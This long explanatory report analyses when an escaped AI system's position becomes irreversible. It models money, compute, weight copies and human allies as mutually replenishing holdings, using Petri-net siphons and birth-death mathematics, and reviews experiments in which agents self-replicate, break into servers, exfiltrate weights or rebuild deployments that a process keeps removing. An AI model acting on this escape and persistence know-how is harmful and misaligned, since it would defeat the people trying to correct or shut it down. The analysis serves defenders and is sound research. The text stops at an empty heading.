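# When an AI system's position becomes irreversible: money, compute, copies and allies that can replace one another

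## What an AI system can hold, and what revoking it means

In AI safety research, loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Most work on the subject concerns prevention. A smaller part deals with what happens after people discover a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers never intended) and want to shut it down permanently. Whether they succeed depends on what the system has acquired by then, how much of that they can take away, and what the system can do with the rest.

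Suppose a company finds that one of its models has been ignoring instructions and copying files it had no reason to touch. Engineers delete the model from the company's servers and cancel its passwords, which removes everything the company can see. The system loses very little, because some weeks earlier it had opened an account with a cloud provider abroad, paid for three months of server time in advance and installed a copy of itself there. That copy is still running and does small programming jobs for clients who have never met it. It keeps the fees in an online wallet and can use them to rent a second server. A freelance accountant, who thinks it is a small foreign firm, sends out its invoices.

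### Holdings and revocation

A holding is anything an AI system can use to keep running or to act. The main kinds are money, compute, copies and allies. The copy in the example has some of each. Accounts are holdings too, since they are often the only way to reach money or servers.

Compute means the chips and servers on which a model runs. A copy begins with the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model with a little additional software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete when it includes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which both run. An ally is a person, an organisation or another AI system that will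 act for the AI system, whether knowingly or, like the accountant, unknowingly.

A system's position is everything it holds at one time, together with the ways it can use each holding to gain others. Two systems with the same holdings can therefore be in very different positions. For example, a full wallet is worth little to a system if no cloud provider will take payment from it.

Revoking a holding means taking it away, and who can do that depends on the holding. The owner of a machine can delete the copy on it or switch it off. A bank can freeze an account. Somebody has to find an unwitting ally and explain who the client really is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how an organisation's power to act alone shrinks as its AI agents move outwards. The organisation has full reach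 over agents it runs internally, but not over those on a platform it shares with other organisations. The open internet has no central authority. The company in the example could do as it liked on its own servers, but could only send a request to the provider abroad.

Reacquisition means using the remaining holdings to regain a revoked one or get an equivalent. An equivalent is usually enough, since a copy of the system can run on any similar machine. Redundancy and mutual reinforcement both protect a system against revocation. Redundancy means having several holdings of the same kind, so that losing one server leaves two others running. Mutual reinforcement means having holdings of different kinds that can replace one another, as when money in a wallet pays for a new server and the copy on that server earns more money. Redundancy can be illusory if the holdings share a dependency. If all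 three servers depend on a single payment card, blocking the card stops all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### The claim, and the case for a single decisive acquisition

An AI system's position is irreversible against a given group of human defenders if, whichever holdings they revoke with the means and time they have, the system can use the remaining ones to regain what it lost or an equivalent. No single holding determines whether a position is irreversible. Petri nets, a mathematical model of processes that consume and produce resources, can be used to test formally which losses are final.

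In the example, the company left behind a prepaid account, a running copy, a wallet and an accountant, which were enough to rent another machine. If the foreign provider had closed the account while it hosted the only remaining copy, the money would still have been in the wallet, but no copy would have been left to spend it.

This claim combines separate work on autonomous replication, computer security and the containment of escaped systems, and nobody has put it forward as a named doctrine of their own. The closest published support is Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). He calls the infrastructure that an AI system needs its "survival dependencies", including data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He describes a short window in which a capable system has just become independent of its developer but still depends on machines that people can identify,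 because it has not yet built redundant infrastructure. He also warns that if authorities contain a system without eliminating it and then lift the restrictions, they are roughly back where they started. The paper is a conceptual framework, and the length of such a window is conjecture.

Others have located the point of no return in one acquisition, usually the weights. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 essay excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*. His rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model as long as it runs on the developer's servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the developer has to ask the owners of other machines for help, and they may not reply. He judged exfiltration, the copying of weights out of the developer's computers, "likely impossible to reverse", because copies and backups are very easy to make and finding all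 of them is very hard.

This is a strong argument about copies but a weaker one about positions. Weights on a forgotten disk do nothing until somebody supplies a machine, the right software and a way of paying for both. Leike's own account of what follows an escape depends on these things. He thought an escaped model would most likely lack the chips and skill to keep pace with the leading laboratories, and would become outdated. It might find an economic niche, perhaps a criminal one, that covered its cloud bills. Without that income and those servers, the copy cannot run, although anyone who finds it could start it again. The permanent effect of exfiltration is that the developer can no longer be certain that no copy exists elsewhere.

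An AI system might be able to persist through access to its developer's machines alone, without copying its weights elsewhere. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. A blog post, *But have the weights left the server*, then demanded proof that no copy was running on someone else's computer. One commenter replied that such proof might not settle the matter, because a system could go on running on the developer's own machines if it kept the software around the model and valid credentials, which it would have to keep renewing. A search for stolen weights would miss such a system. The commenter was speculating about what is possible, and others doubted that the agents had come anywhere near the weights, which laboratories generally keep on separate, better guarded servers.

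In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead place the threshold at autonomous replication, which they say could become a "point of no return" for human oversight. As they use the term, replication includes earning money, obtaining compute, installing copies and adapting to countermeasures. Their threshold is therefore much closer to a whole position than to any single asset a system might steal.

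### Irreversible for whom

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas early writing treated it as a line that a system either crosses or does not. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a matter of degree, grading events by severity and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. It also finds that official definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent, whereas the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* referred to having no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition covers scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

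The word "or" in that phrase matters, and Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on it. Some of his measures stay within a single data centre. Others cut networks or shut down whole cloud regions, and the most drastic switch off the power supply, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. A position that survives the mild measures might not survive the drastic ones, so calling it irreversible means little without stating how much disruption the defenders would accept. He argues that preparation, such as physical shutdown controls in human hands or hardware that cannot run without cryptographic authorisation, could also move some scenarios from impossible to extremely costly.

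The time it takes to revoke a position matters as much as the price. The company in the example already can't reverse the position alone. If the company, the foreign provider and the wallet's operator all acted on the same afternoon, they could probably end it. If they acted one after another over a month, the copy could use the wallet to pay for a new server before its current one was shut down, and then use the new server to refill the wallet.

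Defenders currently have limited tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut down a strong AI system, because it runs across many servers and companies turn servers off individually. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources those agents need. Cutting off resources is a form of revocation, and it works only on resources the defenders can reach.

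### From autonomous replication to self-sovereign agents

The idea that money, compute and copies feed one another took its present form in 2023, in a paper by the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a cluster of four abilities:

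- making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- using money or other resources to obtain more computing power;
- installing its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improving itself;
- recognising when a strategy has failed and adopting another.

The first three form a loop in which money buys compute, compute runs copies, and the copies can earn more money. The ability to change strategy keeps the loop going when somebody breaks it. The team deliberately left the theft of weights, and escape in general, out of the threshold because they wanted a measure of risk that would hold even if the weights had already leaked. This is nearly the opposite of treating the leak as the decisive event.

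They then built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the day, and gave them twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing a consenting student's login. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent researched the wrong person with the same name and wrote a personalised email based on what it found. The team considered the failed tasks much easier than real replication and judged the agents far from capable of it, but warned that the tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would be. Replication experiments since 2025 have gone well beyond those results.

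Rogue replication occurs when an AI system copies itself to new machines and sustains itself there without any human in control. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with introducing it as a distinct threat in 2024. They point out that defenders cannot contain such a system at a single point because they have to disable every copy. They also report that developers have since given the ability less weight. Anthropic originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence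 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for rogue replication as "speculative", based on two studies with conflicting results, but their review only covered models up to mid-2025.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a more demanding concept, the self-sovereign agent. This is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without needing continued human participation. It has four properties. Operational independence means it can carry out tasks without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it can acquire, manage and spend enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can migrate, replicate or restart across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour,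 strategies or tools as conditions change.

The persistence property describes a system that no single actor can easily stop, which leaves open whether several actors could stop it together.

Qu and colleagues also set out stages on the way to full self-sovereignty. An agent that earns enough to cover its costs but still runs on one host, or through one identity-checked account, stops when the host shuts it down, however much money it has. It becomes persistent only when it can set up new instances elsewhere faster than defenders remove them. Such an agent need not be misaligned or have escaped, since a developer might release one on purpose, for profit or as an experiment. Qu and colleagues think fully self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term but accept that none exists yet.

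### Two meanings of resisting deactivation

Resisting deactivation outside the laboratory could mean very different things. An AI system might keep redundant copies with several cloud providers, pay for them in different ways, and have the surviving copies start a replacement whenever one goes down. Or it might break into secured private computing clusters and run there in a decentralised form.

Infiltrating private clusters is much harder than spreading across cloud providers. The largest models are built for specialised hardware and particular server arrangements, so making one run on somebody else's cluster would take a team of engineers even with the owner's permission. Spreading across cloud providers takes accounts, payments and ordinary deployment skills. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required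 to rent servers, and that persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. Two forecasters who agree about all of this could still give opposite answers about resistance to deactivation because one is thinking of rented servers and the other of private clusters.

The means of revocation also depend on where the system runs. Cloud providers can close accounts and refuse payments, and if they act together and quickly, they may shut down every copy before a replacement starts. These measures don't work against a system inside a private cluster, because it no longer pays for its compute. Only the cluster's operators can remove it, and they would first have to notice it.

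## Which losses can be made good, and how fast

How much a revocation achieves depends on which of the system's other resources can replace what it lost. It also depends on how many servers defenders miss, since finding 49 out of 50 still leaves one running, and on whether the system adds servers faster than defenders remove them.

### Siphons

A Petri net is a list of things and the rules by which some of them produce others. Carl Adam Petri introduced these nets in 1962, and researchers now use them to study, among other things, networks of chemical reactions. Feliu and Shiu (2025), in *From chemical reaction networks to algebraic and polyhedral geometry*, point out that the things can also be animals or classes of people, and one of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic. In that model, infected people infect susceptible ones and eventually stop being infectious. Once nobody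 is infected, the epidemic is over, however many susceptible people remain, because the only rule that produces an infected person requires someone who is already infected.

The infected are a siphon in this model. Shiu and Sturmfels (2009), in *Siphons in chemical reaction networks*, define a siphon as a non-empty set of things such that every rule producing a member of the set also needs a member as an input. If every member is at zero, no rule can bring any of them back. Angeli, De Leenheer and Sontag, in *A Petri net approach to the study of persistence*, proved that siphons are exactly the sets with this property, and wrote that an emptied siphon "will never be full again". They wanted to know whether a chemical could die out during a reaction without anyone removing it. Defenders facing an AI system empty the set themselves, so the result is useful to them because it shows that no rule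 can then refill it.

Which sets are siphons does not depend on how fast the rules operate. Angeli and colleagues wanted a test that did not need reaction rates, because these are hard to measure inside a cell. Defenders would have a similar difficulty with an escaped AI system. They could hardly know how quickly it would earn its rent, but they might be able to judge whether it could earn money at all.

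### A worked example

The model below is an illustration, and its rules are not taken from any published study. The system has four kinds of holding: weights (W), compute (C), money (M) and an ally (A). Five rules connect them.

- W + C gives M: a running copy earns money.
- W + C + M gives more C: a running copy with money rents more servers.
- W + C gives more W: a running copy duplicates its weights.
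- W + C gives A: a running copy recruits an ally.
- A + M gives C: an ally with access to the money rents a server.

For simplicity, using a holding does not use it up.

A set of resources is a siphon if nothing outside it can refill it once it is empty. Weights alone are a siphon, because the only rule that produces weights needs a running copy, and a running copy needs weights. Compute alone is not, because an ally with money can rent a new server without the system's help. Compute and the ally together are a siphon, because with both gone, nobody can rent a server and no running copy can recruit anybody. Compute and money together are also a siphon, since the ally has nothing to spend and no copy is running to earn more.

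The smallest siphons are therefore {W}, {C, A} and {C, M}. If defenders seize only the money, the running copy earns more. If they seize only the compute, the ally rents a replacement, and if they remove only the ally, the copy recruits another. Taking both the money and the ally has no lasting effect while a copy is still running, because the copy can regain both. In general, the resources that stay lost are those in the largest siphon within the set that defenders emptied. There is always a single largest one because the union of siphons is itself a siphon, as *Persistence and stability of a class of kinetic compartmental models* (2022) notes.

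The order of removal matters in a shutdown plan because all the members of a siphon have to be empty at the same moment. Otherwise, those that remain can refill the others, as the wallet and the server could in the opening example if defenders acted one after another. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* reports a comparable result from simulations, in which two drugs given together usually worked better than the same drugs given in sequence, except where cells could easily become resistant to both.

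Small changes to the rules can alter the list of siphons considerably. If the ally is willing to donate money, which adds the rule "A gives M", seizing compute and money is no longer final, because the ally pays for a new server. {C, M} therefore drops off the list. If the developer has also published the weights, the ally can download them, which adds "A gives W". Deleting every copy the system has made is then no longer final either. The smallest siphons are now {C, A} and {W, A}.

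| Rules | Smallest siphons | Removals with a lasting effect, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The five rules above | {W}, {C, A}, {C, M} | 11 |
| The same, and the ally donates money | {W}, {C, A} | 10 |
| The same, and the ally can also download the weights | {C, A}, {W, A} | 6 |

The last column counts the 15 ways to completely remove one or more of the four kinds of holding. Every siphon in the table contains weights or compute, so the system cannot run if any of them is emptied.

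With all seven rules in force, a removal is final only if it includes the ally. If defenders deleted all the weights, seized all the servers and froze all the money, the ally would download the weights again, provide some money and rent a machine. Removing only the ally would not be enough, since a running copy could find another ally. "The ally" means everyone who would do this for the system, which could be a large and changing group if the weights are public.

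### What the example leaves out

Nobody can be sure of having listed every rule, and mistakes of omission all point the same way. Adding a rule to a Petri net can destroy a siphon but cannot create one. A defender who overlooks some route by which the system can regain a holding will therefore judge some removals to be final when they are not, and will never make the opposite mistake for that reason. (Listing a route that does not work in practice has the opposite effect.)

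Defenders could easily overlook a supply of copies from outside. If a careless developer keeps losing copies, or hobbyists keep releasing them, new weights appear regardless of what the system itself holds. Weights then no longer belong to any siphon, meaning a set of resources that stays empty once emptied. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) works out how a continuing supply affects a population that would otherwise die out. Suppose that each escaped copy leaves 0.9 successors on average, so that every line of copies eventually ends, but that one new copy escapes in each generation. By Cadotte's formula, the population settles at 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten copies, and stays there for as long as the escapes continue. If the supply grows because the developer runs more and more agents, the escaped population grows too. Defenders can solve that problem only by stopping the escapes, not by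 hunting down copies that have already escaped.

The example also ignores that money runs out. *Autocatalysis in Reaction Networks* (2013) calls a siphon "drainable" if the network's own reactions can empty it. Nothing drains in the example, because using a holding does not use it up. In a more realistic version, the ally might spend the last of the money on one server. If defenders seized that server before it had earned anything, compute and money would both be at zero, and the system would have lost a siphon even though nobody had frozen its wallet. Repeatedly seizing one kind of holding can therefore work, although the simple model implies that it always fails. It will not work every time, and the paper notes that many networks with drainable siphons never run dry.

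The model also leaves out delays. A siphon is a set that the system can never refill once it is empty, but a set that is not a siphon may still take a year to refill. Whether a year's delay is long enough depends on what defenders can do in that time.

The hardest requirement to meet in practice is that a siphon has to be completely empty. Even {W}, which looks like the easiest target in the first row of the table because it has only one member, is hard to empty, since every copy of the file has to be deleted, including any on a disk in a drawer. Leike's argument about exfiltration was that nobody could be confident of finding them all. In the model, one remaining copy counts the same as a thousand. In reality the number matters, because a single copy might be lost to bad luck before it could do anything, and a thousand almost certainly would not all be lost that way.

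### Fifty holdings and one sweep

Suppose a system has 50 servers, each running a copy, and defenders search for all of them at once. They have a 95% chance of finding each server, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, and on average they miss two or three. To have a 95% chance of finding every server, they would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

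Repeating the sweep will probably help less than a simple calculation implies. Two sweeps would find everything with a probability of 88%, and three with a probability of more than 99%, if the AI system replaces nothing in the meantime and the servers missed the first time are no better hidden than the others. Neither condition is likely to hold. A server that escaped one search may well have escaped for a reason, such as being in a country where nobody looked, and will probably escape the next. Defenders also need to estimate how many servers they have missed, or they won't know when to stop.

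Two of the five rules in the worked example, renting more servers from a running copy and duplicating weights, only produce more of something the system must already have. They create redundancy, which makes a siphon harder to empty, but deleting them would not change the list of siphons. The other three rules, earning money, recruiting an ally and having the ally rent a server, replace one kind of holding with another. They create mutual reinforcement and determine which sets are siphons.

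A system with 50 servers but no money or allies can be harder or easier to finish off than one with a single server, a single wallet and a single ally, depending on what defenders can find and reach. This comparison assumes that they cannot get at the weights of either system. If they find each holding with a probability of 0.95, they finish off the 50-server system 7.7% of the time. To finish off the one-server system, they need the server and at least one of the other two holdings, and they succeed about 95% of the time. If they instead find every server but have no power over the wallet or the ally, perhaps because both are abroad, the 50-server system is finished after one sweep, while the one-server system gets a new server as soon as the ally can rent one. Redundancy protects a system against defenders who search imperfectly, while mutual reinforcement protects it against defenders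 who cannot reach every kind of holding. A system with both would be much harder to deal with than either of these.

### Copies that multiply while defenders remove them

A sweep happens once, but copies may keep multiplying while defenders search. The simplest mathematical model of this is the linear birth-death process, one of the models in *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (Bansaye and Méléard, 2015). Each copy starts new copies at an average rate of b per day, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of d per day. The process is linear because total births and removals are both proportional to the number of copies.

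Let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. Either defenders remove the copy before it has started another, which has a probability of d/(b + d), or it starts another first, with a probability of b/(b + d). In the latter case there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which happens with a probability of q². This gives the equation

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] q²

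and its two solutions are 1 and d/b. The correct one is d/b if b is larger than d, and 1 otherwise, as *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) also finds. If the system starts with n copies, all n lines have to die out independently, so the probability is (d/b)ⁿ. *Single-cell mutational burden distributions in birth-death processes* (2023) uses the same formula for populations of cells, and *Multiscale Modelling of Birth-Death Processes* (2026) multiplies the chances of separate lines in the same way.

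The table gives the probability of extinction when each copy starts another at a rate of 0.12 per day, or roughly once every eight days. The rates are only illustrative, and actual doubling times have to be measured in replication experiments.

| Removal rate per day | Starting with 1 copy | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 0.11 | 92% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 0.12 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

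If there is only one copy, defenders who remove copies slightly more slowly than new ones appear will still probably win by luck. With 50 copies, luck has almost no effect, and the result depends on whether the removal rate reaches the growth rate. Raising the removal rate from 0.10 to 0.11 then gains a defender very little. This is a strong reason to act early, and also a reason to measure both rates. Some tests have begun to pit removal against growth. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's deployed services while the agent tries to keep them running.

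The 100% in the bottom row is the chance of eventual extinction, which can take a long time. If removal exactly matches growth at 0.12 per day, a population that starts at 50 has only a 32% chance of dying out within a year. A deterministic model, which leaves out chance, would show a constant 50 copies for ever. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin use this kind of exactly balanced population in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* to show that such a model can be wrong about survival. If the removal rate rises to 0.15 per day and defenders sustain it throughout, the chance of extinction is about 49% after three months and 96% after six.

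### When fifty copies count as one

All of these calculations assume that defenders find or miss each copy independently. But the copies all run the same weights, so a pattern of behaviour that exposes one could expose the rest. They may also rely on the same cloud provider, software or wallet.

A common-cause failure, such as the blocking of a shared payment card, changes these figures. If defenders have a 95% chance of finding the one card that pays for all 50 servers, they have a 95% chance of complete success, compared with 7.7% if they had to find each server independently with the same 95% chance. Having 50 servers still protects the system against other problems, such as a hardware fault in one of them.

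The same thing happens to populations that grow. Suppose the 50 copies that had a 0.01% chance of dying out also face a 1% chance each day that a single event shuts them all down, such as a provider closing a group of linked accounts. The chance that the population lasts 100 days is then at most 37%, whether it starts with 50 copies or 5,000. Events that remove only some of the copies can also reverse growth. With b at 0.12 and d at 0.10, the population doubles about every 35 days, so an operation that removed half of the copies every 30 days, on top of the daily removals, would make it shrink.

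Ecologists have studied this difference for decades. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) summarises the classical finding. When chance events affect individuals separately, the average time to extinction rises exponentially with population size, so even a modest increase in numbers adds a lot of safety. When conditions vary for everyone at once, it can rise only as a power of population size, which is much slower. *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008) finds that if bad conditions last long enough, the time to extinction does not depend on population size at all. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) finds that in large populations, the separate accidents of individuals hardly matter compared with what happens to all of them together. These results concern plants, animals and cells, and nobody has tested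 them on AI systems, though the reasoning does not depend on biology.

A common cause can also remove different kinds of holding at once. In the siphon model, the ally is not a siphon under the original five rules, so removing the ally should have no lasting effect. But suppose the ally keeps the only key to the wallet and rents every server under their own name. Arresting that person then removes the ally, the money and the compute together, which empties two siphons and leaves only a file of weights on a disk. Defenders could miss this opportunity if they list a system's holdings but don't check what each one depends on.

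Sharing also has advantages for the system. If one copy can use a security flaw to get onto a new machine, all the others can too. In Cadotte's example, a shared shock either doubles or halves a population's growth in each generation, with equal odds. If the shocks persist, so that good generations follow good ones, the population triples within two generations half of the time. If good and bad shocks alternate, it never triples in that time, even though the odds in any one generation are the same. Defenders who know only the average conditions could therefore badly misjudge the risk of a sudden surge.

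### When removal speeds up or falls behind

So far we have assumed that the removal rate per copy is constant. It might rise as the population grows, because a large population is more conspicuous and attracts more investigators. Bansaye and Méléard describe the logistic version of the birth-death process, in which each individual's death rate increases in proportion to the number of others. Extinction is then certain, even if copies in a small population replicate faster than defenders remove them.

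This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because extinction can take centuries. If b is again 0.12, and each copy's removal rate is 0.10 per day when it is alone and rises by 0.002 for every other copy in existence, growth stops at 11 copies. A population of that size dies out after about seven months on average. If the increase per copy is ten times smaller, growth stops at about 100 copies, and the average time to extinction is several centuries. Extinction is certain in both cases, but in the second the defenders have, for practical purposes, only capped the population. A cap may be worth having, but 100 copies would still be running, and their number could start to grow again if the defenders lost interest.

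Removal per copy could also fall as the population grows. A team that can remove at most five copies a day can shrink a population of 20, which adds 2.4 a day, but not a population of 50, which adds six. Above about 42 copies, additions exceed removals, and the gap widens every day. This seems at least as plausible as the logistic case early in an incident, when the number of trained investigators is fixed. Automated detection would help because its capacity can grow with the number of copies.

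### When copies help one another to grow

The growth rate may not be constant either. In Cadotte's model of two lines of agents, one might supply credentials that the other needs to replicate, while the other supplies computing capacity. On its own, each line shrinks by a quarter every generation, but it multiplies faster the more there is of the other. Starting from one unit each, the two lines together reach about 128 units after 15 generations, whereas one line alone would shrink to 0.013. Removing one line completely makes the other die out. Defenders who can't find every agent in a line can instead reduce both lines to a quarter of a unit or less, because both then shrink.

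Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that cooperate in breaking into computers. In their model, N agents jointly try to add to their number and succeed with probability p(N), which rises with N. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one, and over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The population grows if κ × p(N) is greater than μ and shrinks if it is smaller. There can therefore be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even if no individual agent's ability changes. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

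In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a population above a critical size of about 463 can still replace its losses. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them dwindle and might wrongly conclude that 500 would do the same. If a stronger defence raises losses by a quarter, so that the agents need to succeed 25% of the time, their formula gives a critical size of about 2,900.

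Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They assume that losses stay proportional to the population and that servers and stolen credentials never become scarce. Coordination could also break down in large groups. In a variant that allows for this, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. The public data they could compare with their curve covered groups of one, four and 16 agents, working on tasks other than replication.

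If something like their threshold exists, defenders could let a population die out by cutting it below the critical size and keeping up the pressure. They would not have to find every copy, so this would be much easier than emptying a siphon. It would not work against agents that are capable enough individually, because a single copy could add others faster than defenders remove them. Defenders would then have to find every copy.

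## Copies and compute: what AI systems have been shown to regain

The worked example assumed that a running copy can duplicate its weights and acquire more servers. Tests since 2025 have shown that current AI systems can do both, at least against undefended machines. There is much less evidence that they can regain what they lose, because in nearly all of the experiments nobody took anything away from the system while it was spreading.

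The systems were also acting on instructions. Air and colleagues distinguish between whether a system can replicate and whether it would try, and they cite mixed evidence on the second question. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in late 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts. In another team's experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Defenders who already know that a system is misaligned and trying to survive can set aside the question of whether it would try, since they mainly need to know what it can do.

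### Copying onto a machine that is already open

RepliBench, a set of tests the Institute published in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing the model on new compute and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, according to Air and colleagues. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would pass about half the time.

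RepliBench also scored each ability separately, so it could not show whether a model would succeed at all of them in a row. If a system had an independent 50% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four in about 6% of attempts.

A 2025 study by a team at Fudan University tested the whole copying process, and 11 of 32 AI systems produced a working copy of themselves without human help. Air and colleagues point out that the systems had direct access to the copy's destination. With that access, a system running the fairly small model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time.

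An earlier Fudan study reported self-replication success rates of 50% for one Llama model and 90% for one Qwen model, neither of which was among the strongest at the time. The online post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* found gaps in the study's statistics and noted that the models had put their copies on a separate filesystem. A separate filesystem can be on the same machine as the original, in which case the copy protects the system if somebody deletes the original file, but not if somebody switches off the server.

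These results suggest that once an AI system has access to a machine, copying itself there is ordinary system administration. Defenders therefore have little reason to assume that an escaped model will lack the skill to install itself. It is harder to establish whether the model can find an accessible machine and keep control of it.

### Rebuilding while something keeps removing copies

The February 2026 version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the experiment closest to reacquisition. The researchers put an agent in charge of a service running on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and told it to keep the service available. They warned it that somebody might scale down existing services to free up resources, and said it must take "appropriate measures" if the number of running instances fell. An automated process then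 kept reducing that number.

The instructions did not mention copying or moving. But adding instances to the existing deployment (the group of instances that the cluster manages as a unit) was pointless, because the process would remove them too. The agent could permanently solve the problem only by starting a separate deployment that the process did not affect.

All but three of the 21 model variants noticed the losses in every run and set out to reverse them. Eighteen of the 21 started at least one new instance in some of their runs, but only seven ever escaped by setting up a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40%.

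The typical failure was to rebuild in the same place. One Qwen model raised its old deployment to nine instances and, when the number fell, raised it to nine again. All nine instances shared a dependency, so they were no safer than one. Other models moved successfully but then acted as if they had not. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a stable replacement, checked the original deployment, found that it was still shrinking and created another replacement. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three instances in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%.

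The test was easy for the agent in several ways. It had permission to create new deployments, the software it needed was already stored where the cluster could fetch it, and it did not have to pay for anything or break into anything. The removal process acted only on the original deployment and never searched for a replacement, though a human administrator could have found one by listing everything on the cluster. The test also ran inside a single cluster, so whoever operated it could have stopped the agent by switching the cluster off.

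However, none of these models is newer than mid-2025, and later models do much better on related tasks. A model released today may not get stuck raising the same deployment to nine.

In an earlier experiment in the same series, agents had to keep a service responsive as demand changed, and nobody told them to copy themselves. Some models replicated less when resources were short, but a threat of shutdown could make them try again even when their instructions forbade replication.

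### Taking machines by breaking in

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, required their agents to take compute rather than use a cluster they had permission to use. The agent ran on one server and received the address of another, which hosted a web application with a single planted security flaw. It had to break in, install a model there with the software around it, and get the new copy to answer requests. The table gives the results against the first target.

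| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
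| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another developer's model on a machine it has broken into. Palisade used these runs to estimate what open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, will be able to do once they catch up. Qwen3.6-27B, which did copy itself, already matched GPT-5.4 when refusals are excluded.

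Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target whenever they did not refuse the task, but they usually failed to install a working model on it. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often, and nearly all of its improvement came from installation, so tests of hacking ability alone would have missed most of the change.

The copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy did the same to one in Finland, and that copy reached a fourth machine in India. Each target had a different flaw to exploit. The sequence took two hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. They had set up each machine in advance so that the next target was always at the same address.

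Chains succeeded much less often than this demonstration might suggest. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time against the second machine and 6% against the third. To produce more than one new copy on average, a copy would have to attack more than three such targets at a success rate of 33%, or about 17 at 6%. It might well have time to do so, since each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. The supply of suitable targets is a more serious constraint than time.

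### A worm that retries

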